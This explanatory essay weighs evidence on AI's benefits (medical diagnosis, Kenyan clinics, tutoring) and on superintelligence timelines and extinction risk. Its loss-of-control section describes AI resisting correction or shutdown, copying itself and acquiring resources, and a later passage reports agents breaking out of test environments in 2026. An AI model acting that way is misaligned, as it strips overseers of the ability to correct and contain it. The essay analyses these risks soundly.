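Forecasters also care about consistency, because a city can't start an evacuation, cancel it six hours later and then start again. When Hurricane Lowell approached Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's model had the smallest track errors overall, but its early forecasts shifted much more than the official ones. Franklin thought the official forecast had settled on the right track sooner. In 2025, too, DeepMind's model had the most accurate tracks while the official forecast was the most consistent from run to run, according to ClickOrlando's *The future of forecasting* (2026). The Hurricane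 Center's forecasters use DeepMind's output in their own forecasts, so the comparison isn't really between people and AI.

### Diagnosing simulated patients

In both the German and the American surveys, the public liked medicine best of the uses of AI. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, in *Science*. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* gives the share of correct diagnoses.

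| Cases | MAI-DxO | Generalist physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83.2% | 36.1% |
| 325 more typical cases from emergency departments | 80.3% | 46.8% |

*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version of the test. Each case starts with two or three sentences about the patient. The physician or AI system can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a final diagnosis. A separate language model, the "gatekeeper", has the full case file and reveals only the information requested. If the physician or AI system orders a test that the patient's real doctors never ran, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result, because "not available" would hint that the test was on the wrong track. Another model scores the diagnosis from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 counts as correct.

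MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors, including one who keeps a list of likely diseases, one who argues against the leading theory and one who objects to expensive tests. In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. A model without the five roles ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitiser first and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

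The roles matter less with newer models. GPT-5 with a short prompt got 78.9% of the hard cases right in the 2026 study, and the roles added only about four percentage points, according to UA.News' *Microsoft system diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. In the emergency cases, the roles made no significant difference to accuracy or cost. Most of the accuracy therefore comes from models that anyone can already use.

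The physicians' scores depend a lot on the test's rules. In the 2025 version, they weren't allowed to look anything up and got 20% of the hard cases right. In the 2026 study, they could use reference materials. They were also generalists working alone, whereas a hospital would normally send such difficult cases to specialists, whom Microsoft didn't test. The results show that AI is much better than a lone generalist at these cases, but not how it compares with a good hospital.

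Nori and colleagues point out that they couldn't measure how often the system finds a disease that isn't there, because none of the journal's patients were healthy. The emergency cases don't fully solve this problem, because they cover only people ill enough to be admitted to hospital. Suppose that one in 1,000 people with a headache has a brain tumour, and that a system catches every tumour but also suspects one in 2% of the others. Among 10,000 people with headaches, it would find all ten tumours and raise about 200 false alarms. Each false alarm could mean a scan, weeks of worry and sometimes a risky biopsy.

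The study also could not measure effects on patients' health, because real doctors had already treated all of them. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another *Science* study from 2026 with the same limitation, in which an OpenAI model often outperformed doctors on real emergency cases from a Boston hospital. Microsoft plans a study at that hospital in which patients will talk to its system alongside their normal care. Researchers will compare the system's recommendations with the doctors' decisions. This will show how often they agree, but not whether patients would recover faster if doctors followed the AI.

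### A trial in Kenyan clinics

Finding out whether AI improves health requires giving it to some clinicians but not others and following their patients. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that did this at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who treat patients after a three-year diploma, to work with or without a tool called AI Consult. It used GPT-4o to check the officers' notes as they typed and showed a green, yellow or red signal. One officer said a yellow alert led her to listen to a baby's heart and find a defect she would otherwise have missed.

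The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, such as death or symptoms that didn't go away. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% of the others. After adjusting for differences between clinics and officers, however, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI lowered the odds of failure by 23%.

The two results can both be right. Suppose that AI lowers the rate of treatment failure from 4% to 3% at a clinic with sicker patients, and from 1% to 0.8% at another clinic. If the AI group has 3,000 patients at the first clinic and 1,000 at the second, and the control group has the reverse, the overall failure rate is 2.45% with AI and 1.75% without it. The trial had a similar imbalance, with one clinic supplying 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the control group's.

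The adjusted estimate of five fewer failures per 1,000 patients is also very uncertain. The range is from 13 fewer to one more, so the estimate isn't statistically significant. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, said a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference (Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026)).

A null result from these clinics may understate what AI could do elsewhere. The clinics already audited their care regularly, which left less to improve. Officers in the two groups also worked side by side and could share what they learned. GPT-4o is also now an old model. But a clinic with worse care may also have worse records for the AI to check.

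### A chatbot that helps until students lose it

*Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment with nearly a thousand secondary students in Türkiye. In each session, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic before the students practised. Some practised with a standard chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a guided tutor based on the same model, and the rest with only their books and notes. Afterwards everyone took an exam without any help. The table compares each AI group with the students who had no AI.

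| | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Guided tutor | 127% higher | No significant difference |

These are relative changes. If students without AI scored 30 out of 100 on both the practice problems and the exam, those with the standard chatbot would score about 44 on the practice problems and 25 on the exam.

Bastani and colleagues think the students used the standard chatbot as a crutch. Many asked it for the answer. Practice helps because students have to find a method, get stuck and work out what went wrong, and someone who copies an answer skips all of that. The guided tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' advice about common mistakes, and it was instructed to give hints without revealing the answer, so its students still had to do some of the thinking.

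The standard chatbot was also wrong about half the time, so some students may have learned bad methods from it. Today's models rarely make mistakes in school mathematics, which removes that source of harm but makes copying more tempting.

The guided tutor raised practice scores by 127%, but the exam showed no sign that its students had learned more than those with books. A company that reported only practice scores could truthfully advertise that improvement.

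The chatbot's effect went from good to bad within a single lesson, but the experiment doesn't show what would happen over several years. Students who do badly in an exam might stop copying, or they might fall further behind as each new topic builds on the last. Adults will usually have AI available, so the practice score is arguably the one that matters, but someone who has never learned the method will find it hard to notice when the AI has misunderstood the problem.

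### From performance to benefit

The UN panel called AI's benefits conditional, and the Kenyan trial shows how much can get lost between good advice and better health.

| Step | Result in the trial |
|---|---|
| AI gives good advice | Experts rated 92% of 1,000 pieces of advice behind red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate |
| Clinicians act on it | They followed 20% of it fully and 57% partly |
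| Care improves | The odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.7 times as high |
| Patients recover | No significant difference |

(An odds ratio of 1.7 is smaller than it sounds. If half of the plans would have been appropriate without AI, about 63% would be appropriate with it.)

Installing an AI tool doesn't guarantee that clinicians will use it. In the trial, officers were free to ignore AI Consult, and nobody rewarded them for using it. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), an earlier study at the same network of clinics, found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. In that study, however, the network had designed the tool around clinicians' normal work and actively encouraged them to use it. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* found that health workers at two clinics in Nigeria changed their prescriptions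 for more than half of their patients after getting AI feedback. That is high uptake, but the changes weren't necessarily improvements.

Users need training to know when to disagree with the tool. The officer who found the heart defect said its advice was helpful about half the time. An experienced clinician can ignore the unhelpful advice, but a new one may not recognize it. Agweyu and colleagues also worry that clinicians who rely on AI for years could lose their own skills, much as the Turkish students failed to build theirs.

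Access tends to be worst where the need is greatest. Sub-Saharan Africa has about 0.3 physicians per 1,000 people, compared with an average of 3.9 in the mostly rich countries of the OECD. AI Consult costs four cents per patient, but it needs electronic records, and Agweyu and colleagues tested it in a private network of urban clinics that already had them. For *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low-resource settings* (2026), Rutunda, Williams and colleagues collected 5,609 questions from 101 community health workers in Rwanda and compared AI's answers with those of local clinicians. This test is more relevant than an American medical exam, but it still measures only the quality of the advice.

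The largest gains may require people to change how they work. The median consultation in Kenya took 11 minutes with or without AI, so the clinics couldn't treat more patients. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford researcher who wasn't involved in the trial, thinks AI could help most by widening access to care, for instance by drafting notes so that clinicians can see more patients. To do this, clinics would have to reorganise their appointments and decide who is responsible for mistakes in the drafts.

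Even an excellent forecast can't protect people unless they have somewhere safe to go, a way to get there and enough trust in the warning to leave their homes. In October 2025 DeepMind's model helped the Hurricane Center predict that Hurricane Melissa would strengthen rapidly and hit Jamaica, but the storm still killed dozens of people there. The forecast may well have saved lives, but nobody can count how many people would have died without it. There is therefore very strong evidence that hurricane forecasts are accurate, but much weaker evidence that they benefit society.

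### Do benefits and harms face the same standard?

AI optimists can fairly complain that critics demand a randomised trial as evidence of a benefit but accept much weaker evidence of a harm. Microsoft's 83% and a model's score on a test of weapons knowledge are both measures of capability. Critics who dismiss the first because no patient has got better have the same reason to dismiss the second, since nobody has been harmed. The experts who put the chance of an AI catastrophe above 10% had no trial to base their estimates on, and nobody could run one.

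Some reactions to medical AI results have been too favorable. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, responded to results from a simulation by saying that the period when AI could substantially improve healthcare "is finally here", which was a big conclusion to draw from a simulation. News coverage of the Kenyan trial reported an adjusted 23% decrease in treatment failures and explained that it wasn't statistically significant, but left out that the raw failure rate was slightly higher in the AI group. If the adjusted estimate had been a 23% increase with the same uncertainty, people selling medical AI would probably have called it noise.

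It is reasonable to worry about a harm on weaker evidence than it takes to celebrate a benefit, because some harms can't be undone and the people harmed may not be the ones who gain. Trials are also bad at finding rare harms. Agweyu and colleagues judged that AI caused none of the serious adverse events in their trial, which had 4,693 patients in the AI group. By a standard rule of thumb, when something happens to none of *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For this trial, that is about one in 1,600, or 640 serious harms per million patients. Agweyu and colleagues warn that their trial doesn't show that care with AI is equally safe.

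But waiting for conclusive evidence can also hurt people. If the trial's best estimate is right, the tool would prevent about 5,000 treatment failures per million patients. A regulator who counts only the harms of using a tool will tend to wait too long, particularly when the tool is cheap and a clinic can switch it off if problems appear.

It seems best to describe the evidence for harms and benefits on the same scale, but to require more evidence when a mistake would do more harm. The climate panel's terms work for both. There is medium evidence that AI Consult improves treatment plans, but only limited evidence about patients' health or rare harms. A clinic could reasonably use it anyway while continuing to track what happens to patients. A school could likewise choose a guided tutor over a standard chatbot based on the Turkish experiment alone, because it would lose little if later studies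 found no difference. Letting AI treat patients without a clinician would need much better evidence, since a wrong diagnosis could kill someone before anybody checked it.

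## Superintelligence

People usually cite superintelligence as the example of a distant, speculative prospect, and ten years ago most AI researchers would have agreed. In Oren Etzioni's 2016 survey, 92.5% of the 80 respondents thought it was more than 25 years away or would never come. In an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the online publication Cybernews, only 12.7% thought it might take more than 25 years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*.

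This comparison is rough. Etzioni asked fellows of an American association, while Cybernews accepted people who had contributed to any paper on AI, including unreviewed ones. Cybernews also defined superintelligence slightly less strictly, as considerably better than the best experts in a wide range of fields rather than in practically every field. But these differences probably can't explain such a large change.

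### How the expected date moved

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked experts when machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), the median expert expected this around 2040 to 2050. The experts thought superintelligence would follow within another 30 years.

AI Impacts has run a similar survey four times with a stricter definition. Its "high-level machine intelligence" can do every task better and more cheaply than people. That is close to superintelligence, although a machine only slightly better than people at everything would also count. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers for AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). They collected the newest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026, according to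 Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). The table shows when researchers thought the chance of such machines would reach 50%.

| Survey | Expected year | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

Only eight years passed between the first survey and the last, but the event came 27 years closer.

The years in the table are much less reliable than the trend, which is informative because the question stayed the same. AI Impacts also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, and the answer in late 2024 was 2098, 56 years later than the answer for every task. In 2023 the gap was about 69 years. Both questions are about what machines could do, not whether employers would use them. A machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every job, so the two answers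 should be almost the same. Changing the question therefore moves the date far more than eight years of progress in AI did.

The sample also has problems. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, about 10% of people replied, and 1,580 responses remained after the researchers removed people they had invited by mistake. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented because these companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. If those employees expect faster progress, the survey's dates are too late. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about what it can achieve, which would make the dates too early.

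### Forecasts made in 2026

Most recent forecasts are about artificial general intelligence (AGI), and forecasters disagree about what that is. Cybernews defined it as a system at least as good as a well-trained person at a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it wasn't trained for. By that definition, 22.3% of the researchers it surveyed thought AGI already existed, and another 43.7% expected it within five years. Yet 52.4% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. These shares add up to more than 100%, so some of them must expect AGI soon but think it needs a breakthrough, or have found the questions confusing. Only 5.9%, about six people, thought superintelligence already existed.

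Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (October 2026). He means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, and has suggested testing for it by training a system only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity. Shane Legg, another founder, gives a 65% chance of "minimal AGI" before 2028, by which he means an agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (November 2026). An agent could meet Legg's definition and fail Hassabis's test, because almost nobody in 1911 could have derived general relativity. Neither forecast is about superintelligence.

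Outside the field, the Institute for Security and Technology surveyed 111 American national security professionals between April and July 2026. About half had worked in the Defense Department. *AI and the Future of National Security* reports that the median best guess for AGI was 2032, and that the median respondent was 90% confident it would come by 2040. The institute's summary doesn't define AGI, so respondents may have had anything from Legg's agent to Hassabis's in mind. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, supported the survey.

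Economists may use "AI risk" to mean economic dangers that don't depend on superintelligence. The Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026), a September column introducing a poll of economists, starts with the fear of extinction but soon moves on to the investment boom. The largest cloud companies look set to invest around $800 billion in 2026, and the column raises the concern that overpriced shares and such concentrated spending could endanger the wider economy.

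In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group known for its alarming forecasts, proposed slowing AI research to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal shows how far expectations have moved, since Müller and Bostrom's experts thought that even human-level AI would probably not arrive before 2040, without anyone slowing it down.

### What the results in mathematics add

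Most of the researchers' forecasts are older than the most impressive evidence. The AI Impacts respondents answered in December 2024. In November 2026, mathematicians proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in their field, with the help of AI. *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a LessWrong analysis from December 2026, looked at the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. People and AI systems had resolved 32 of them in the previous six months, more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025.

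In at least one demanding field, AI can do things that the best human experts had tried and failed to do for decades. That is part of what Etzioni and Cybernews meant by superintelligence. Anyone who thought superintelligence was a century away because machines would never have original ideas now has reason to expect it sooner.

Mathematics may be unusually easy for AI to master. A computer can check a proof, so an AI system can make millions of attempts and find out each time whether it succeeded. Nobody can check a plan for running a hospital or ending a war that way. AI might therefore be far better than people at mathematics for years before it can outperform a good hospital manager.

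It's also unclear how quickly success in research will lead to better AI. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) discusses systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes to itself, including changes that make it better at changing itself. The essay cautions that such results don't by themselves show a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Each improvement may be harder to find than the last, in which case progress would slow even with AI doing the work.

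### Two probabilities behind one number

Forecasts of arrival don't say what will happen afterwards. The chance that superintelligence arrives by some date and causes extinction is

chance of arrival by that date × chance of extinction if it arrives

Suppose that Ada thinks superintelligence is unlikely by 2050 but very dangerous, while Ben thinks it is likely and fairly safe.

| | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
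| Superintelligence arrives by 2050 | 20% | 80% |
| It causes extinction if it arrives | 50% | 12.5% |
| It arrives and causes extinction | 10% | 10% |
| It arrives and doesn't cause extinction | 10% | 70% |

If someone asks Ada and Ben only about the risk of extinction, they both say 10% and seem to agree. But if the mathematical results convinced them both that superintelligence would certainly arrive by 2050, Ada's estimate would rise to 50% and Ben's only to 12.5%.

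They would also disagree about a ban. If it worked perfectly until 2050, both would think it removed a 10% risk of extinction by then. But Ben would think it also removed a 70% chance of getting superintelligence safely, while Ada would put that chance at only 10%. They should agree about safety research, though. If it halved the danger of superintelligence, both would lower their estimates of extinction risk to 5%.

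The calculation leaves out extinction caused by weaker AI, for example if terrorists used a system well short of superintelligence to design several pathogens at once. Anyone who takes this risk seriously has to add it separately.

Published estimates rarely show the two parts. People in the field often give a "p(doom)", their best guess at the chance that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Some mean literal extinction, while others include outcomes such as the collapse of civilisation, as Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains. Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) reports the estimate of Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* reports the estimates of Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI. *An International Agreement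 to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes a range given by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive.

| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | Extinction | Ten years | Over 10% |
| Irving | Extinction | None given | About 50% |
| Williams | Extinction | Three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | 70% |
| Amodei | Something going catastrophically wrong for civilisation | None given | 10–25% |
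| AI Impacts, late 2024 (median) | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | None given | 10% |

These estimates can't be ranked from optimistic to pessimistic. Williams's 70% applies only if nobody regulates AI or organises a slowdown, so someone who expects governments to act could accept it and still think the overall risk is much lower. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030. An estimate without conditions already includes the forecaster's guess about such measures, so a low one is not an argument against regulation, because the forecaster may be counting on regulation to reduce the risk.

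In the AI Impacts survey, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in late 2024. The question has no deadline, so expecting advanced AI sooner should not by itself have changed the answer. But researchers may have decided that an earlier arrival would leave too little time to prepare. The increase may also be exaggerated, since people tend to answer in round numbers such as 5 and 10.

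The median also doesn't show how widely the researchers disagreed. A quarter of them said 1% or less and a quarter said 25% or more, according to Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*. The mean was 18.3%, well above the median, because some people gave very high numbers.

This disagreement persists even when everyone is asked about the same outcome and deadline. The Swedish newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts to estimate the chance that advanced AI would cause extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of human control over the future, before 2050. Three mathematics professors in Gothenburg said 60–80%, others thought the risk was low and the evidence very weak, and a third group said nobody knew enough to give a number (Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*).

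Asking people about extinction may also make them worry about it more. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* made this criticism of the 2023 AI Impacts survey. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, avoided the problem by asking more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3% named existential risk. This is compatible with the median of 10%, because someone who sees a 10% chance of extinction may still worry more about misinformation, which seems certain. In the late 2024 AI Impacts survey, 83% thought that AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with the wrong goals.

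The American public gives even less precise answers. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) reports on a Politico poll of 2,064 adults in September 2026, taken days after warnings from AI researchers made headlines. In the poll, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI would eventually destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Like "likely", a "moderate" risk does not correspond to a specific probability.

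### Why it is both the best and the worst outcome

The same abilities could let a superintelligence end all disease or cause human extinction, though people often list these as separate effects of AI. To cure every disease, a system would have to understand human biology far better than any scientist does, design new molecules and direct laboratories. Such a system could also design a disease. Whether it cured diseases or created them would depend on its goals and on who controlled it, and forecasters know much less about these than about what it could do.

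Many researchers expect a good outcome from high-level machine intelligence but see some chance of a terrible one. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33), gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Of those who thought bad outcomes more likely, 59% gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

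A person can consistently expect superintelligence to be good overall and still see a serious risk of catastrophe. Someone might see a 65% chance that it makes life much better, a 25% chance that it makes little difference and a 10% chance that it kills everybody. A survey that asks whether AI will be good or bad overall would accurately count this person as an optimist, but it would leave out the 10%, which a government would most want to know about. Among the Cybernews respondents, 48.5% expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run, while 30.4% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and some could easily have given both answers.

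One reader who commented on Hanania's article pointed out that much of the chance of survival comes from the chance that AI never becomes superhuman. Ada thinks people have a 90% chance of avoiding extinction from superintelligence by 2050, but 80 of those 90 percentage points come from futures in which it doesn't arrive. She can't use the 90% to argue that building it would be a good bet, because she thinks building it would have a 50% chance of killing everyone.

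### How people could lose control

The argument that superintelligence could escape human control usually has four parts. Companies and governments are giving AI agents more tasks and more freedom to decide how to do them. Developers can't reliably give these agents exactly the goals they intend. An agent with slightly wrong goals has a reason to resist correction, because it is less likely to achieve those goals if someone changes them or switches it off. A system much better than people at hacking, planning and persuasion could resist successfully.

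The third part doesn't require the system to hate people or want to live. Suppose a company tells an AI system to maximise its profits. The system can't earn anything while it is off, so staying on helps it follow the instruction. Copying itself and acquiring money would help too. These steps would also help with almost any other goal, which is why researchers worry about them even though they can't predict what the goals will be.

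The risk could grow if AI improves quickly. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) describes a nightmare scenario in which AI improves AI faster than people can understand or contain. A developer might miss a problem in a system that improves over five weeks but notice it if the same improvement took five years.

Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board in September 2026, thinks people would probably lose control permanently if they built superintelligence with present alignment methods. Christiano is more tentative about mass death, writing only that "most people could die" if control is lost. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes another statement, in which Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

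The last step, from lost control to extinction, needs a separate argument. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people live all over the world in very different circumstances, and that some could probably adapt even after an unprecedented disaster. A financial collapse or a regional war would not kill everyone. Someone who predicts extinction has to explain why every attempt to intervene, survive and adapt would fail. By this standard, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence for only one early step in the long argument for extinction.

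People could also lose control without any disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a gradual version in which people hand AI more and more important decisions until they can no longer take them back. A government might let AI set interest rates because it does this better than the central bank, then let it write budgets, and later find that nobody remembers how to do either. Each handover could be sensible at the time. This version doesn't require AI to deceive anyone, but it would take longer, and people would have more chances to stop.

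Of the national security professionals, 33% expected that within ten years AI would operate beyond human control, with no way to regain it. Far fewer people would have said so in 2016. The professionals were more cautious about deaths, with only 40% seeing even a 5% chance that by 2050 AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least ten million people, or about one in 800 of those alive today.

### AI as normal technology

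The best-known reply is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They call AI "normal" to compare it to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously, but over decades and under human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent. It places mice, people and future machines on a single scale of intelligence and assumes that power increases automatically with intelligence. They think we should ask instead how much power a system has to change the world. People today have far more power than people 10,000 years ago because they have better tools and institutions, not better brains. AI is another such tool, so the fair comparison is between AI alone and people who use AI.

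They also expect people to keep control of AI systems by ordinary means, such as monitoring the systems, limiting what they can access and making them easy to shut off. A company won't let a system run a factory until it has worked reliably on less important jobs. If the system followed instructions in absurdly literal ways, the company would find out long before the system had the power to hurt many people.

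One argument for slow change distinguishes new AI methods from the products that use them and from the adoption of those products. Factory owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers before they benefited from electricity, and AI faces similar delays, especially where mistakes can kill people.

The evidence from 2026 supports the last argument best. People use AI for only a fraction of the work it could do, and the Kenyan clinicians fully followed 20% of their tool's most urgent alerts. Even if superintelligence arrived next year, hospitals and courts would probably take many years to reorganise around it.

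Other parts of their case look weaker than they did in 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor thought there were few important intellectual tasks at which AI could outperform people by as much as it does in chess. Mathematics now looks like one of them. They also predicted that AI wouldn't be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. AI has since out-persuaded elite debaters, but those experiments measured opinions on political issues. People who change their minds about a policy aren't necessarily acting against their interests, so nobody has properly tested the prediction.

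The main disagreement is about whether AI can become dangerous without society's cooperation. If it can't, slow adoption gives people decades to notice and fix problems. But a company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to wait for hospitals or courts to adopt it. In the Cybernews survey, 26.2% thought AI could already improve itself with little human help. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the outside world would still limit how fast AI improves, since a system has to learn about most things through slow and costly experience. That seems right for running a hospital but not for mathematics or software, where a system can practise on a computer.

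Sanger and Volz describe in *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* how AI agents at OpenAI and other developers broke out of their test environments in 2026 and acted on real outside systems. These incidents show that agents can pursue a task past the limits people set and that those limits can fail, but not that the agents wanted power or that people couldn't stop them.

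These cases count against the view that ordinary precautions will be enough if companies apply them, because companies with strong reasons to be careful still got them wrong. The cases also fit Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that failures will show up while the damage is small enough to learn from. Whether the damage stays that small depends on how quickly capabilities grow compared with the precautions.

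Williams's forecast can be tested sooner than Narayanan and Kapoor's. Theirs covers decades, so slow adoption over the next five years would support it but wouldn't prove much about 2045. Williams put the chance of extinction within three years at 70% if nobody regulates or slows AI. If nobody does and people are still alive in late 2029, that would count against the estimate, though it left a 30% chance of survival.
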